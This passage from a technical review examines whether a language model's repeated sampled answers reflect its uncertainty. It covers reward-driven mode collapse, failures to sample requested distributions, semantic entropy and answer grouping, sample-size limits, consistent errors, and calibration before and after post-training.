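This increases up to q = 1. Matching scores 0.58, as it did for the person with one sample, and always answering "yes" scores 0.70. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general rule that right-or-wrong scoring favours the most probable answer. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure towards a single outcome comes from the objective itself.

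Developers often soften that pressure with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If π₀ is the starting model's answer distribution and π is the new one, training then maximizes:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

R(y) is the expected reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best distribution. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a constant λ to the slope for each answer. Setting the slope to zero gives:

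R(y) − β [ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β). In the example, "yes" has an expected reward of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3, so training multiplies the odds of "yes" by exp(0.4/β). If the starting model matched at 0.70, the results are:

| Strength of penalty, β | Probability of "yes" after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.78 |
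| 0.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 0 (no penalty) | 1 |

The solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior. But exp(R/β) isn't evidence about the answer. The developer chooses β, so the same knowledge can produce any frequency from 0.7 to 1.

When several answers earn equal rewards, however, the penalty keeps them in their original proportions, as *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves. A model that divided its answers evenly among heat, fuel and oxygen would continue to do so. Without the penalty, output diversity keeps falling as training continues, according to *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025).

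Preserving diversity can reduce the number of problems a model solves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a penalty of β = 0.3 with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, using a half-billion-parameter model. On one task, the penalized model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts and the other model solved 80%. On a mathematical task, the penalized model solved 21% and the other model solved 82%.

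These derivations describe the ideal end point of training, which real models may not reach. They also give little information about how training on one kind of question changes the answers to another.

### Asking for a distribution

The simplest test is to tell a model which probabilities to use. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to output "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, using a new call for each answer. As the stated probability rose, every model switched abruptly from almost always answering "0" to almost always answering "1". When the prompt asked for "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" nearly every time. Raising the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2, its highest setting, made almost no difference.

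In one task, a fragment of genetic material fits two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments have been assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. To keep the final counts accurate, a model should assign new fragments to A 40% of the time. All five models calculated this proportion but still chose B almost every time, so misunderstanding the request does not explain the failure.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found the same gap in GPT-4o. When told to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the model chose A in all 200 calls, but it described the distribution correctly when asked for the probabilities. For some target distributions, the leading token's logit was more than 14 units above the next token's. Turning a difference that large into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of nearly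 17.

Jang and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. They measured total variation distance, the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

| Model family | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

Post-training made the match worse in every family. This fits the reward argument, but rewards can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's post-training involved no reinforcement learning. It used example answers and log loss, which should favour matching. Perhaps each prompt came with a single definite answer, so a model that matched the examples would also give definite answers. In another family, OLMo-2, most of the increase in distance came before reinforcement learning. The distance grew from 0.24 to 0.32 after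 training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

Newer models still maximize on tasks where people tend to match probabilities. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave six models nine different target probabilities. When the two options had unequal probabilities and the models reasoned before answering, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the likelier option, and GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one 6 times out of 960.

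A model may neither match probabilities nor maximize. When Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered without reasoning, it favoured whichever option the prompt's instruction named first, choosing it 56% of the time even when that option's stated probability was 1%. With reasoning, it almost always chose the most probable option.

Letting a model see its earlier answers brings the totals closer to the target but makes them too regular. Foster asked Gemma 4 to make ten choices in a row, picking one option with probability 1/3. It chose that option exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. This may help explain a more favourable result in *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), where some generated samples fitted the target even better than truly random ones, which is a reason to doubt that the draws were independent. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice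 Players* (2026) likewise reports modest success when models generate many values together and failure when they generate each value in a separate request.

In Foster's tests, a random-number tool cut the average gap between requested and observed frequencies from 16–19 percentage points to 1–3.

### Uncertainty that the prompt does not supply

Producing a distribution on request is a different task from matching one's own uncertainty. A prompt that asks for A 70% of the time involves no uncertain fact, so it tests only whether the model can turn a stated number into token probabilities. The capital question states no probabilities, so any match would have to come from what the model learned in training. A model could fail every request for random letters and still answer "Paris" at a rate that reflects its uncertainty. It could also pass those requests by using a random-number tool, whose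 output doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) similarly treats failure to follow a specified distribution as one of several kinds of miscalibration.

The gene task gives a reason for caution about models that reason before they answer. Once these models had explicitly estimated the probabilities as 40/60, they chose the more likely option, which resembles the threshold rule that Smolin and Wilder found in strong models. If such a model treats factual questions the same way, its answers will vary only when its reasoning reaches different results in different runs.

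Prompts that describe a chance event without asking for a random choice fall between these two tasks. In *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) gave models unfinished sentences, such as one about the sum of two dice, and measured the probability the models assigned to each ending. The models did well on multiple-choice questions about the same odds, but the probabilities they assigned to the endings often differed from the true ones. Irrelevant details, such as the result of an earlier independent event, also changed the assigned probabilities.

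In one case, Llama-3.3-70B received statistics on burnout, anxiety and depression among hospital staff. On a multiple-choice question about a worker's risk of anxiety, it gave the correct answer with 99.96% probability. In free text, it first named anxiety as the most likely condition, but then calculated a higher risk for burnout (14.56%) than for anxiety (10.54%).

Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tried to distinguish sampling from near-deterministic answering by adapting the chained questions used with people. They told a model how many of ten coin flips were heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100. A program then simulated ten flips of a coin with the predicted bias, and the result was used in the next question. If the model samples from a posterior, its predictions should converge to the same distribution wherever the chain starts.

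If a model instead repeats the observed proportion, its chain drifts until all ten flips match and then stays there. A chain that starts with six heads ends at all heads 60% of the time. Anyone who assumed the model was sampling would wrongly conclude that, under its prior, every coin lands the same way each time. GPT-4o mini followed this pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B reached the same distribution from every starting point, and all six models did so on a question about life expectancy.

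A shared end point is weak evidence of stochastic decisions, though Cui and Yu interpret it as a sign of them. Suppose a model always predicts the posterior mean under a uniform prior, (heads + 1)/12. After ten tails it predicts 8 heads in 100, so its chain never gets stuck and its starting point eventually stops mattering, even though the model never samples. The test can identify some deterministic models, but passing it doesn't show that a model samples from a posterior.

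Riccio, Maturo and Brezeanu (2026), in *Energy estimates of open-weight large language models across stated food weights*, asked seven models for the calories in exact weights of 168 foods and looked at the probabilities directly. Each model's own estimates supplied two candidate answers. The remembered value was its estimate for the food with no weight given, and the computed value was its estimate of calories per gram multiplied by the stated weight. Suppose a model gives 200 calories for a food with no stated weight, and 2 calories per gram. For a 25-gram portion, the remembered value is 200 and the computed value is 50. If the model were unsure which value to use and sampled from that uncertainty, some answers would fall near 50 and others near 200.

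Riccio and colleagues found that the probability almost never split in this way. In all seven models, a distribution centred on one value fitted better than a mixture of the two candidates. For three models, that value was almost exactly the computed one. For the other four, it usually fell between the two candidates, and for Phi-4 it would typically be about 75 calories in this example. These four models gave substantial probability to values near both candidates on at most 7% of prompts.

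A compromise can be rational, since someone with two noisy measurements of the same quantity should answer somewhere between them. But the spread of the answers should then reflect the remaining error, and it did so poorly. The middle 80% of the probability contained the true energy in only 4 to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. The width of that range separated large errors from small ones with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.71. Repeated samples from such a model can agree closely on a wrong number, without any sign that the model's own calories-per-gram figure implies a different one.

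## Turning repeated answers into a confidence score

Computing a confidence score from repeated answers takes six steps:

1. Fix the prompt and the sampling settings.
2. Draw K fresh samples.
3. Extract the final answer from each response.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
5. Count the answers in each group.
6. Compute a score from the counts.

In the capital example, the counts are 7 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Marseille. The agreement score uses only the largest count (7/10 = 0.7), while semantic entropy uses all three. With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats, it is:

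−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

This is the earlier figure of 1.16 bits in different units. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or 2.30.

Counts of 7 and 3 give the same agreement score as counts of 7, 1, 1 and 1, but their entropies are 0.61 and 0.94 nats, because entropy also depends on how the minority answers are spread. An agreement score of 0.7 can be compared directly with the share of right answers. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it can rank questions by uncertainty but can't be calibrated until someone maps it to one.

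### Extracting and grouping the answers

Responses often contain more than the answer. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) asked a model for the capital of Australia. Several responses named Canberra but added invented details, such as a wrong region or a made-up history. Their software treated these as different answers, so the entropy rose to its maximum even though nearly all the responses agreed on the city. They fixed this by reducing each response to a short answer before grouping. The invented details are still errors, but they concern other questions, so anyone relying on them would need to score them separately.

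Numbers and multiple-choice letters can be grouped by exact match. For free text, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They treat two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" do. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings and 0.33 nats over the two meanings.

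Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their program compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and starts a new group if none match. They checked 300 answers by hand and found the judgments correct 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% of the time on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. They put the question in front of each answer because an answer like "Paris" can't entail anything by itself. Pishehvar and colleagues tried a similar template but dropped it because it made DeBERTa reject matches even between near-identical answers. Researchers therefore need to check the judgments by hand in any new setup.

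Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, chose GPT-3.5 to judge whether one answer entails another, given the question and both answers. Two answers go in the same group only if each entails the other. GPT-3.5 agreed well with human raters, but this rule can still separate answers that agree for practical purposes. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put the answers in two groups and treated the model as uncertain.

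Grouping errors can push a score either way, as the capital example shows:

| Grouping | Counts | Agreement score | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Two "Paris" answers split off because of added detail | 5, 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 1.22 |
| Lyon and Marseille merged | 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| Paris and Lyon merged | 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The method used to group answers can greatly change the result. Mingyi Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. All ten answers fell into one group on 40% of the questions when Liu grouped them by shared pairs of words, and on 79% when Liu grouped them by embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups by embedding, which removes the need for a judge but requires someone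 to decide how close two embeddings must be. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) makes this an explicit threshold. Neither entailment nor embedding is clearly better. With Gemma-2-9B and 16 answers per question, *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.709 for entailment and 0.646 for embeddings on one test, but 0.698 and 0.739 on another.

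Kernel language entropy uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into all-or-nothing groups. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method links each pair of answers with a weight that counts the directions in which entailment holds, then computes an entropy from the whole network. "1998" and "1 October 1998" would count as partly alike because entailment holds only from the full date to the year.

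Judges also make random errors, and comparing a new answer with only one member of each group makes the result depend on the order of the answers. In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Yi Liu (2025) has the judge compare every pair of answers. Spectral clustering then groups answers that have many matches among them, which limits the effect of a few wrong judgments. Liu proves that the error in the entropy is at most a constant times the share of misplaced answers. But for groups of 7, 2 and 1 answers, the bound for one misplaced answer is 1.23 nats, which is more than the largest possible entropy for three groups (1.10), so the guarantee is only informative with many more answers.

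### What ten answers can establish

Even with perfect grouping, ten answers give a rough estimate. If an answer has probability p, its share among K samples has a standard error of:

√( p(1 − p) / K )

For p = 0.7 and K = 10, the standard error is 0.14, and a standard 95% interval around 7 out of 10 runs from about 0.40 to 0.89. With 100 answers the standard error falls to 0.05, and halving it again would take four times as many answers.

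The agreement score also tends to be too high, because it uses the share of whichever group happens to be largest. If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", the larger group in ten answers will contain 62% of them on average.

The entropy estimate has a related bias, which also makes the model look too certain. Marseille has a probability of 0.1, so it has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten answers. Over many batches of ten, the estimated entropy would average 0.69 nats, below the true value of 0.80. The bias is worse when there are many rare answers.

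McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If f answers appear exactly once in n samples, the estimated coverage is 1 − f/n. In the capital example only Marseille appears once, so coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of distinct answers is 3/0.9, or about 3.3. Their full correction combines this with a count based on the entailment judgments. Measured against estimates from 100 answers, it reduced the error of ten-answer estimates in all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets. For Mistral 7B on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. However, they took the groups as given, and splitting answers that mean the same thing biases entropy upwards. This can partly cancel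 the error from small samples, but it may not.

Unanimous answers need particular care, since the standard error formula gives zero when all the answers agree. Suppose that all the other answers together have probability q. The chance of drawing ten identical answers is then (1 − q)¹⁰, which equals 5% when:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

If a model gives the same answer ten times, a different answer could still have a probability of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. A hundred identical answers lower that limit to 3%. A model that gives its most common answer 80% of the time will still give ten identical answers in about one of every nine batches of ten.

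Ranking questions by uncertainty requires less precision than estimating a probability. Pishehvar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect Gemma 3 1B's wrong answers to grade-school math problems. The AUROC was 0.791 with three samples per question, 0.865 with five and 0.862 with ten.

### How well the scores find wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues brought semantic entropy to wide attention by testing it with six models on five datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. Their main version weights each group by the token probabilities of its answers, but a version that only counts answers did about as well. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026), the counting version did better for one model on all eight datasets. People who can see a model's text but not its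 token probabilities therefore seem to lose little by counting answers instead.

Results on newer models are similar on average but vary widely. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) gives these AUROC figures for semantic entropy:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.737 | 0.688 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
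| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.777 | 0.701 |

In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), semantic entropy scored only 0.691 for a Llama 3.2 3B model on TriviaQA, while a simple measure of word overlap scored 0.836. The model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly (6%), compared with 64% in the other study, so the prompts, the grading or the versions of the model must have differed. Having so few correct answers also makes the semantic entropy score uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.86. For Qwen2.5-3B, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than word overlap, at 0.892 against 0.873. When answers are a few words long, comparing their words may work nearly as well as comparing their meanings.

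A high AUROC may also reflect only how hard the questions look. On made-up arithmetic problems, Pishehvar and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.830 with semantic entropy, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations gave 0.839 without running the model. On the grade-school problems, which were a better test, the number of steps in the reference solution gave only 0.649, compared with 0.871 for semantic entropy in their main run. The disagreement between answers therefore did carry information about individual questions.

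Later methods have brought modest gains. McCabe and colleagues ranked kernel language entropy and two estimates of the number of distinct answers above semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers. Another approach steers the model towards answers with different meanings, so it needs fewer samples to find the alternatives. This changes the distribution of the samples, as Liang and colleagues note, so the raw frequencies no longer estimate how often the model would give each answer.

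### The same wrong answer every time

Ten identical wrong answers have an agreement score of 1 and an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may name the right variant of a protein in some runs and the wrong one in others. Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

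Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are. They counted a wrong answer as consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples all had the same meaning. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, against 0.82 to 0.92 for other errors. The low scores follow from the test's design, since they selected errors with no spread and then applied a measure of spread. The trend with model size is more informative. In two model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Resampling would therefore miss a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

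Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 probably inflated the number of consistent errors. If a one-word answer has probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, the answer's probability rises to 0.988 at temperature 0.5. The chance of 15 identical answers then rises from 21% to 83%. At temperature 1, repeated sampling would show disagreement on some of these errors. A second model may help detect the rest. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

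Post-training can also make a model's answers all agree. Mingyi Liu found that ten answers from the base version of Qwen3-14B fell into a single group on 1.0% of questions, compared with 28.5% for the post-trained version. The figure was 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tulu-3, another post-trained model, so the effect depends heavily on the training method. When all the answers to a question fall into one group, entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

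*Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes the problem to entropy measuring how likely an answer is relative to the model's other answers, which may not include the right one. It proposes using the raw logits instead, because their overall level is lost when softmax turns them into probabilities. According to Liu, this improves AUROC by 13% over semantic entropy when all the answers agree.

In long responses, an early error can make later errors consistent across samples. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) checked the claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models. False claims that directly followed another false claim were almost four times as numerous as those that began a run, and their semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower. A model that has just written the wrong university into a biography may name the same wrong professor in every sample, because every sample continues from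 the same mistake.

### Several adequate answers

Sampled answers can also differ without any of them being wrong. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, give the example "What is a date?", which could reasonably be answered with a fruit, a day of the year or a romantic meeting. They propose having a judge mark each sampled answer as adequate or not, and using the share of adequate answers as the confidence score. If a model is asked for a component of the fire triangle and answers "heat" four times, "fuel" three times and "oxygen" three times, its agreement score is 0.4 and its entropy is 1.09 nats, but its confidence score under this method is 1 because every answer is adequate.

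On OPT models, an older open-weight family, this share predicted correct answers better than semantic entropy did, for both ambiguous and clear questions. But the score now depends on the judge's knowledge, so it no longer measures the model's own uncertainty. A judge with the same misconception as the model will mark the wrong answer as adequate every time.

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) isolates the effect of having several right answers by rewriting the same 539 questions in different forms. One form has a single right answer, while another accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The study measures how well each score identifies answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4.1, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several.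 Semantic density, a newer method that combines token probabilities with similarity between answers, fell further, from 0.644 to 0.392.

A third form removes essential context, so the model should ask for clarification. When the study mixed these questions with the clear ones, semantic entropy scored 0.444. The uncertainty scores for the questions with missing context were too low because models often chose one interpretation and answered confidently.

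### Reading the cause from the disagreement

The content of the answers may show why they differ. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden, who served until July, and others named Arthur Meighen, who took office in July. The model evidently had the facts, but the question was ambiguous because both men held the office that year. On another question, five of ten answers said that a flashlight turns electrical energy into chemical energy and then light, while the other five correctly started with chemical energy. That split suggests a gap in the model's knowledge of batteries.

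Nan and colleagues gave ten answers per question to a second model, o1-mini, which labelled the cause of the uncertainty as an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or both. To test the labels, they clarified each question and sampled again. For Llama 3 8B on a set of ambiguous questions, entropy fell by 37% where the label was ambiguity and by 24% where it was missing knowledge. The fall was larger for ambiguity, as it should be if the labels are correct, but the difference is small. Some of the fall would have happened without clarification, because they had selected questions with high entropy, and a second batch of answers to such questions tends to have lower entropy. The method also can't detect ambiguity when the answers all agree, a case that Nahum and colleagues warn about.

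For missing knowledge, they had the second model name the missing fact, searched the web for it and added a passage to the prompt. On uncertain physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. Searching for the question itself might have helped as much, so the improvement doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Of 40 physics and chemistry questions they inspected by hand, 23 were still answered incorrectly after they added the passage. Most of these errors came from mistakes in logic or calculation, not from ambiguity or a missing fact.

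## When answer frequencies match accuracy

An agreement score can serve as a probability only if it is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested dozens of models for calibration and proposed an explanation of when to expect it.

### A classifier made of grouped answers

A language model can be treated as a classifier, which assigns probabilities to a list of classes. A function B assigns each response to a class, and the probability of a class is the total probability of the responses in it.

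If B groups responses by meaning, these probabilities are the answer distribution. The classifier predicts the most probable class, and its confidence is the probability of that class.

B can also group answers by something other than meaning, such as their first letter. That would produce a different classifier from the same model, and a model may be calibrated under one grouping but not another.

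### Calibration and easy improvements

If a model is 70% confident on a large set of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its log loss by shifting some probability away from the most common answer to each question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its top class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no simple reweighting of this kind lowers its loss.

The reweighting multiplies the probability of every response in the top class by a factor e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The factor may depend on the model's confidence but not on anything else about the question. For questions with confidence c and accuracy a, it changes the average loss by:

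ΔL(τ) = ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − a·τ

The logarithm comes from the rescaling, and the other term comes from the questions whose reference answer is in the top class. At τ = 0, the slope of the loss is c − a, or confidence minus accuracy. If the two differ, a small change in τ with the right sign lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no value of τ gives a lower loss than τ = 0, which leaves the model unchanged.

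With c = 0.7 and a = 0.6, the best factor is 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average loss by 0.023 nats. A more general version of the theorem covers models that are nearly calibrated, which this kind of adjustment can improve only slightly.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem does not explain why a real model would have no such improvement left. A language model has no dial for the probability of ending up at "Paris". It can only change the probabilities of individual tokens, starting with the first. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the reweighted next-token probabilities have a simple form:

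new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [1 + (e^τ − 1)·g]

Here g is the chance that the response will end in the top class if it continues with that token. In the capital example, lowering Paris from 0.70 to 0.60 requires these changes to the first token:

| First token | Old probability | Chance of ending at Paris (g) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.55 | 1 | 0.47 |
| "It's" | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
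| "Lyon" | 0.14 | 0 | 0.19 |
| "Marseille" | 0.06 | 0 | 0.08 |

After "It's", the probability of "Paris" must also fall, from 0.60 to 0.49. To get the probability of "It's" right, the model needs an estimate of where a response that starts this way will end, before it has written anything else. The proposed mechanism builds on this observation and has three steps:

1. If a model can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone, it can easily learn the reweightings.
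2. If it can easily learn them, pre-training has already made every reweighting that lowers the loss.
3. If no remaining reweighting lowers the loss, the model is calibrated.

Only step 3 has a full proof. For step 1, the proof shows that a small circuit could compute the new probabilities from the old ones and the values of g, but a function that is easy to represent isn't always easy to learn. Step 2 is an assumption. An earlier theorem supports a version of it, in which a slightly larger network, trained to the lowest possible loss, has already made every improvement that a small network could represent. Real pre-training has no such guarantee, though it would be surprising if it missed large, simple gains.

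The mechanism also requires test questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions.

### Base models that answer directly

They tested the theory in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which showed the model whether to respond with a word or number, a full sentence, or chain-of-thought reasoning, in which it writes out intermediate steps before the answer. They used chain-of-thought reasoning only for mathematics.

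One study drew 50 responses to each question at temperature 1 and grouped the answers. It measured calibration with a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that has no hard bin edges.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, and calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy. A weak model can still be calibrated if its answers vary enough on the questions it gets wrong.

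Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2 shows how much the results change with post-training and reasoning:

| Calibration error | Word or number | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Post-trained model | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

The 0.947 error may partly reflect a model that handled the required format badly. An error that large is possible only if the 50 answers nearly always agree and are nearly always wrong, and few models would be both that consistent and that wrong on competition problems.

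### After post-training

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. The theoretical argument for calibration relies on training with log loss, so it gives no reason to expect calibration once developers train a model on a different objective. It also does not imply that post-training must cause miscalibration.

To separate the effects of different kinds of post-training, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO). Given a pair of responses, DPO raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The fine-tuned version, which was still trained with log loss, was much closer to calibrated than the DPO version. This fits the theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models,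 and the DPO version differs in its training data as well as its loss.

Continuing to train with log loss may not preserve every kind of matching. Jang and colleagues tested a Mistral model that was also trained on example answers, and it was worse than its base model at following requested probabilities.

Two other groups also blame the reward. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, point out that rewarding only right answers gives no penalty for being confidently wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that the weight changes that most improve accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. They train for the two goals separately and report that this matches the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning while greatly reducing overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026),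 in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that post-training also worsened the calibration of token probabilities in all six models they tested, so the problem is not specific to sampled answers.

### Why reasoning can make agreement too low

Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were also miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. Suppose 60% of a model's responses to each of 100 word problems give the right number, and the other 40% are split evenly among ten wrong numbers. In 50 responses to one problem, the right number appears about 30 times and each wrong number about twice. The most common answer is right on practically all 100 problems, but the agreement score is only 0.6, so the calibration error is 0.4. The most common answer would usually still be right if only 30% of the responses gave the right number and 7% gave each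 wrong one.

The agreement score of 0.6 correctly estimates the chance that one more response will be right, but it greatly underestimates the chance that the most common answer is right. Someone who saw all 50 responses should be nearly certain of that answer. On such problems, the responses resemble repeated measurements with independent errors more than draws from a belief about the answer.

According to the theory, calibration fails because the model can't predict its final answer before doing the calculation, so it can't adjust its first token according to that answer. This explains why calibration may fail, but not why the error would be underconfidence rather than overconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

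Nakkiran and colleagues also tested whether models could predict their own answers. They added a small LoRA adapter to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to give the model's final answer without reasoning first. The training targets were 50 answers sampled from the model, so the adapter had to reproduce wrong answers as well as right ones. They scored it on GSM8K questions it had not seen, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's answer distribution to the adapter's.

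With three response styles for each model, there were 15 comparisons. Where the adapter predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated. Most of the poor predictions came from the reasoning style, so this pattern largely repeats the finding that reasoning is associated with miscalibration. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, provides stronger evidence because reasoning can't explain its result. When it answered in sentences without reasoning, its adapter predicted the answers badly and its calibration was poor, as the theory predicts.

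This test is useful partly because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. If the theory is right, a developer could tell from a list of questions alone whether a base model's answer frequencies are likely to match its accuracy on them.

### Tests on reasoning models

Results for models trained to reason are mixed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reported that o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly equalled its accuracy when the model answered each question 100 times. OpenAI had trained o1-preview heavily with reinforcement learning, and it reasoned before every answer. Its good calibration shows that neither kind of training always ruins calibration. This is consistent with the theory, which leaves the outcome open in such cases.

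Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, also report that agreement among ten responses per prompt tracked accuracy well, for both instruction-tuned and reasoning models. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 models on seven datasets, ranging from school science to SciBench, a set of university problems with several dependent calculations. For multiple-choice questions, they asked about each option separately and measured agreement on whether it was correct, which is an easier judgment than picking one answer from an open list.

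The main summary measure that Müller and colleagues use, the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, is also lenient, because a model whose accuracy was always half its confidence would have a perfect correlation. The calibration plots are better evidence, and they describe the plots as well aligned across models and datasets.

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, measured the error directly for nine reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They drew one response to each question and took as its confidence the share of 100 further responses that agreed with it. The average calibration error was 0.037 on mathematics and 0.144 on other questions. A low error is easy to get on easy questions, because a model that is right 91% of the time has an error of only 0.09 if it claims to be certain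 every time. Their figures for five Qwen3 models allow a comparison with that trivial strategy:

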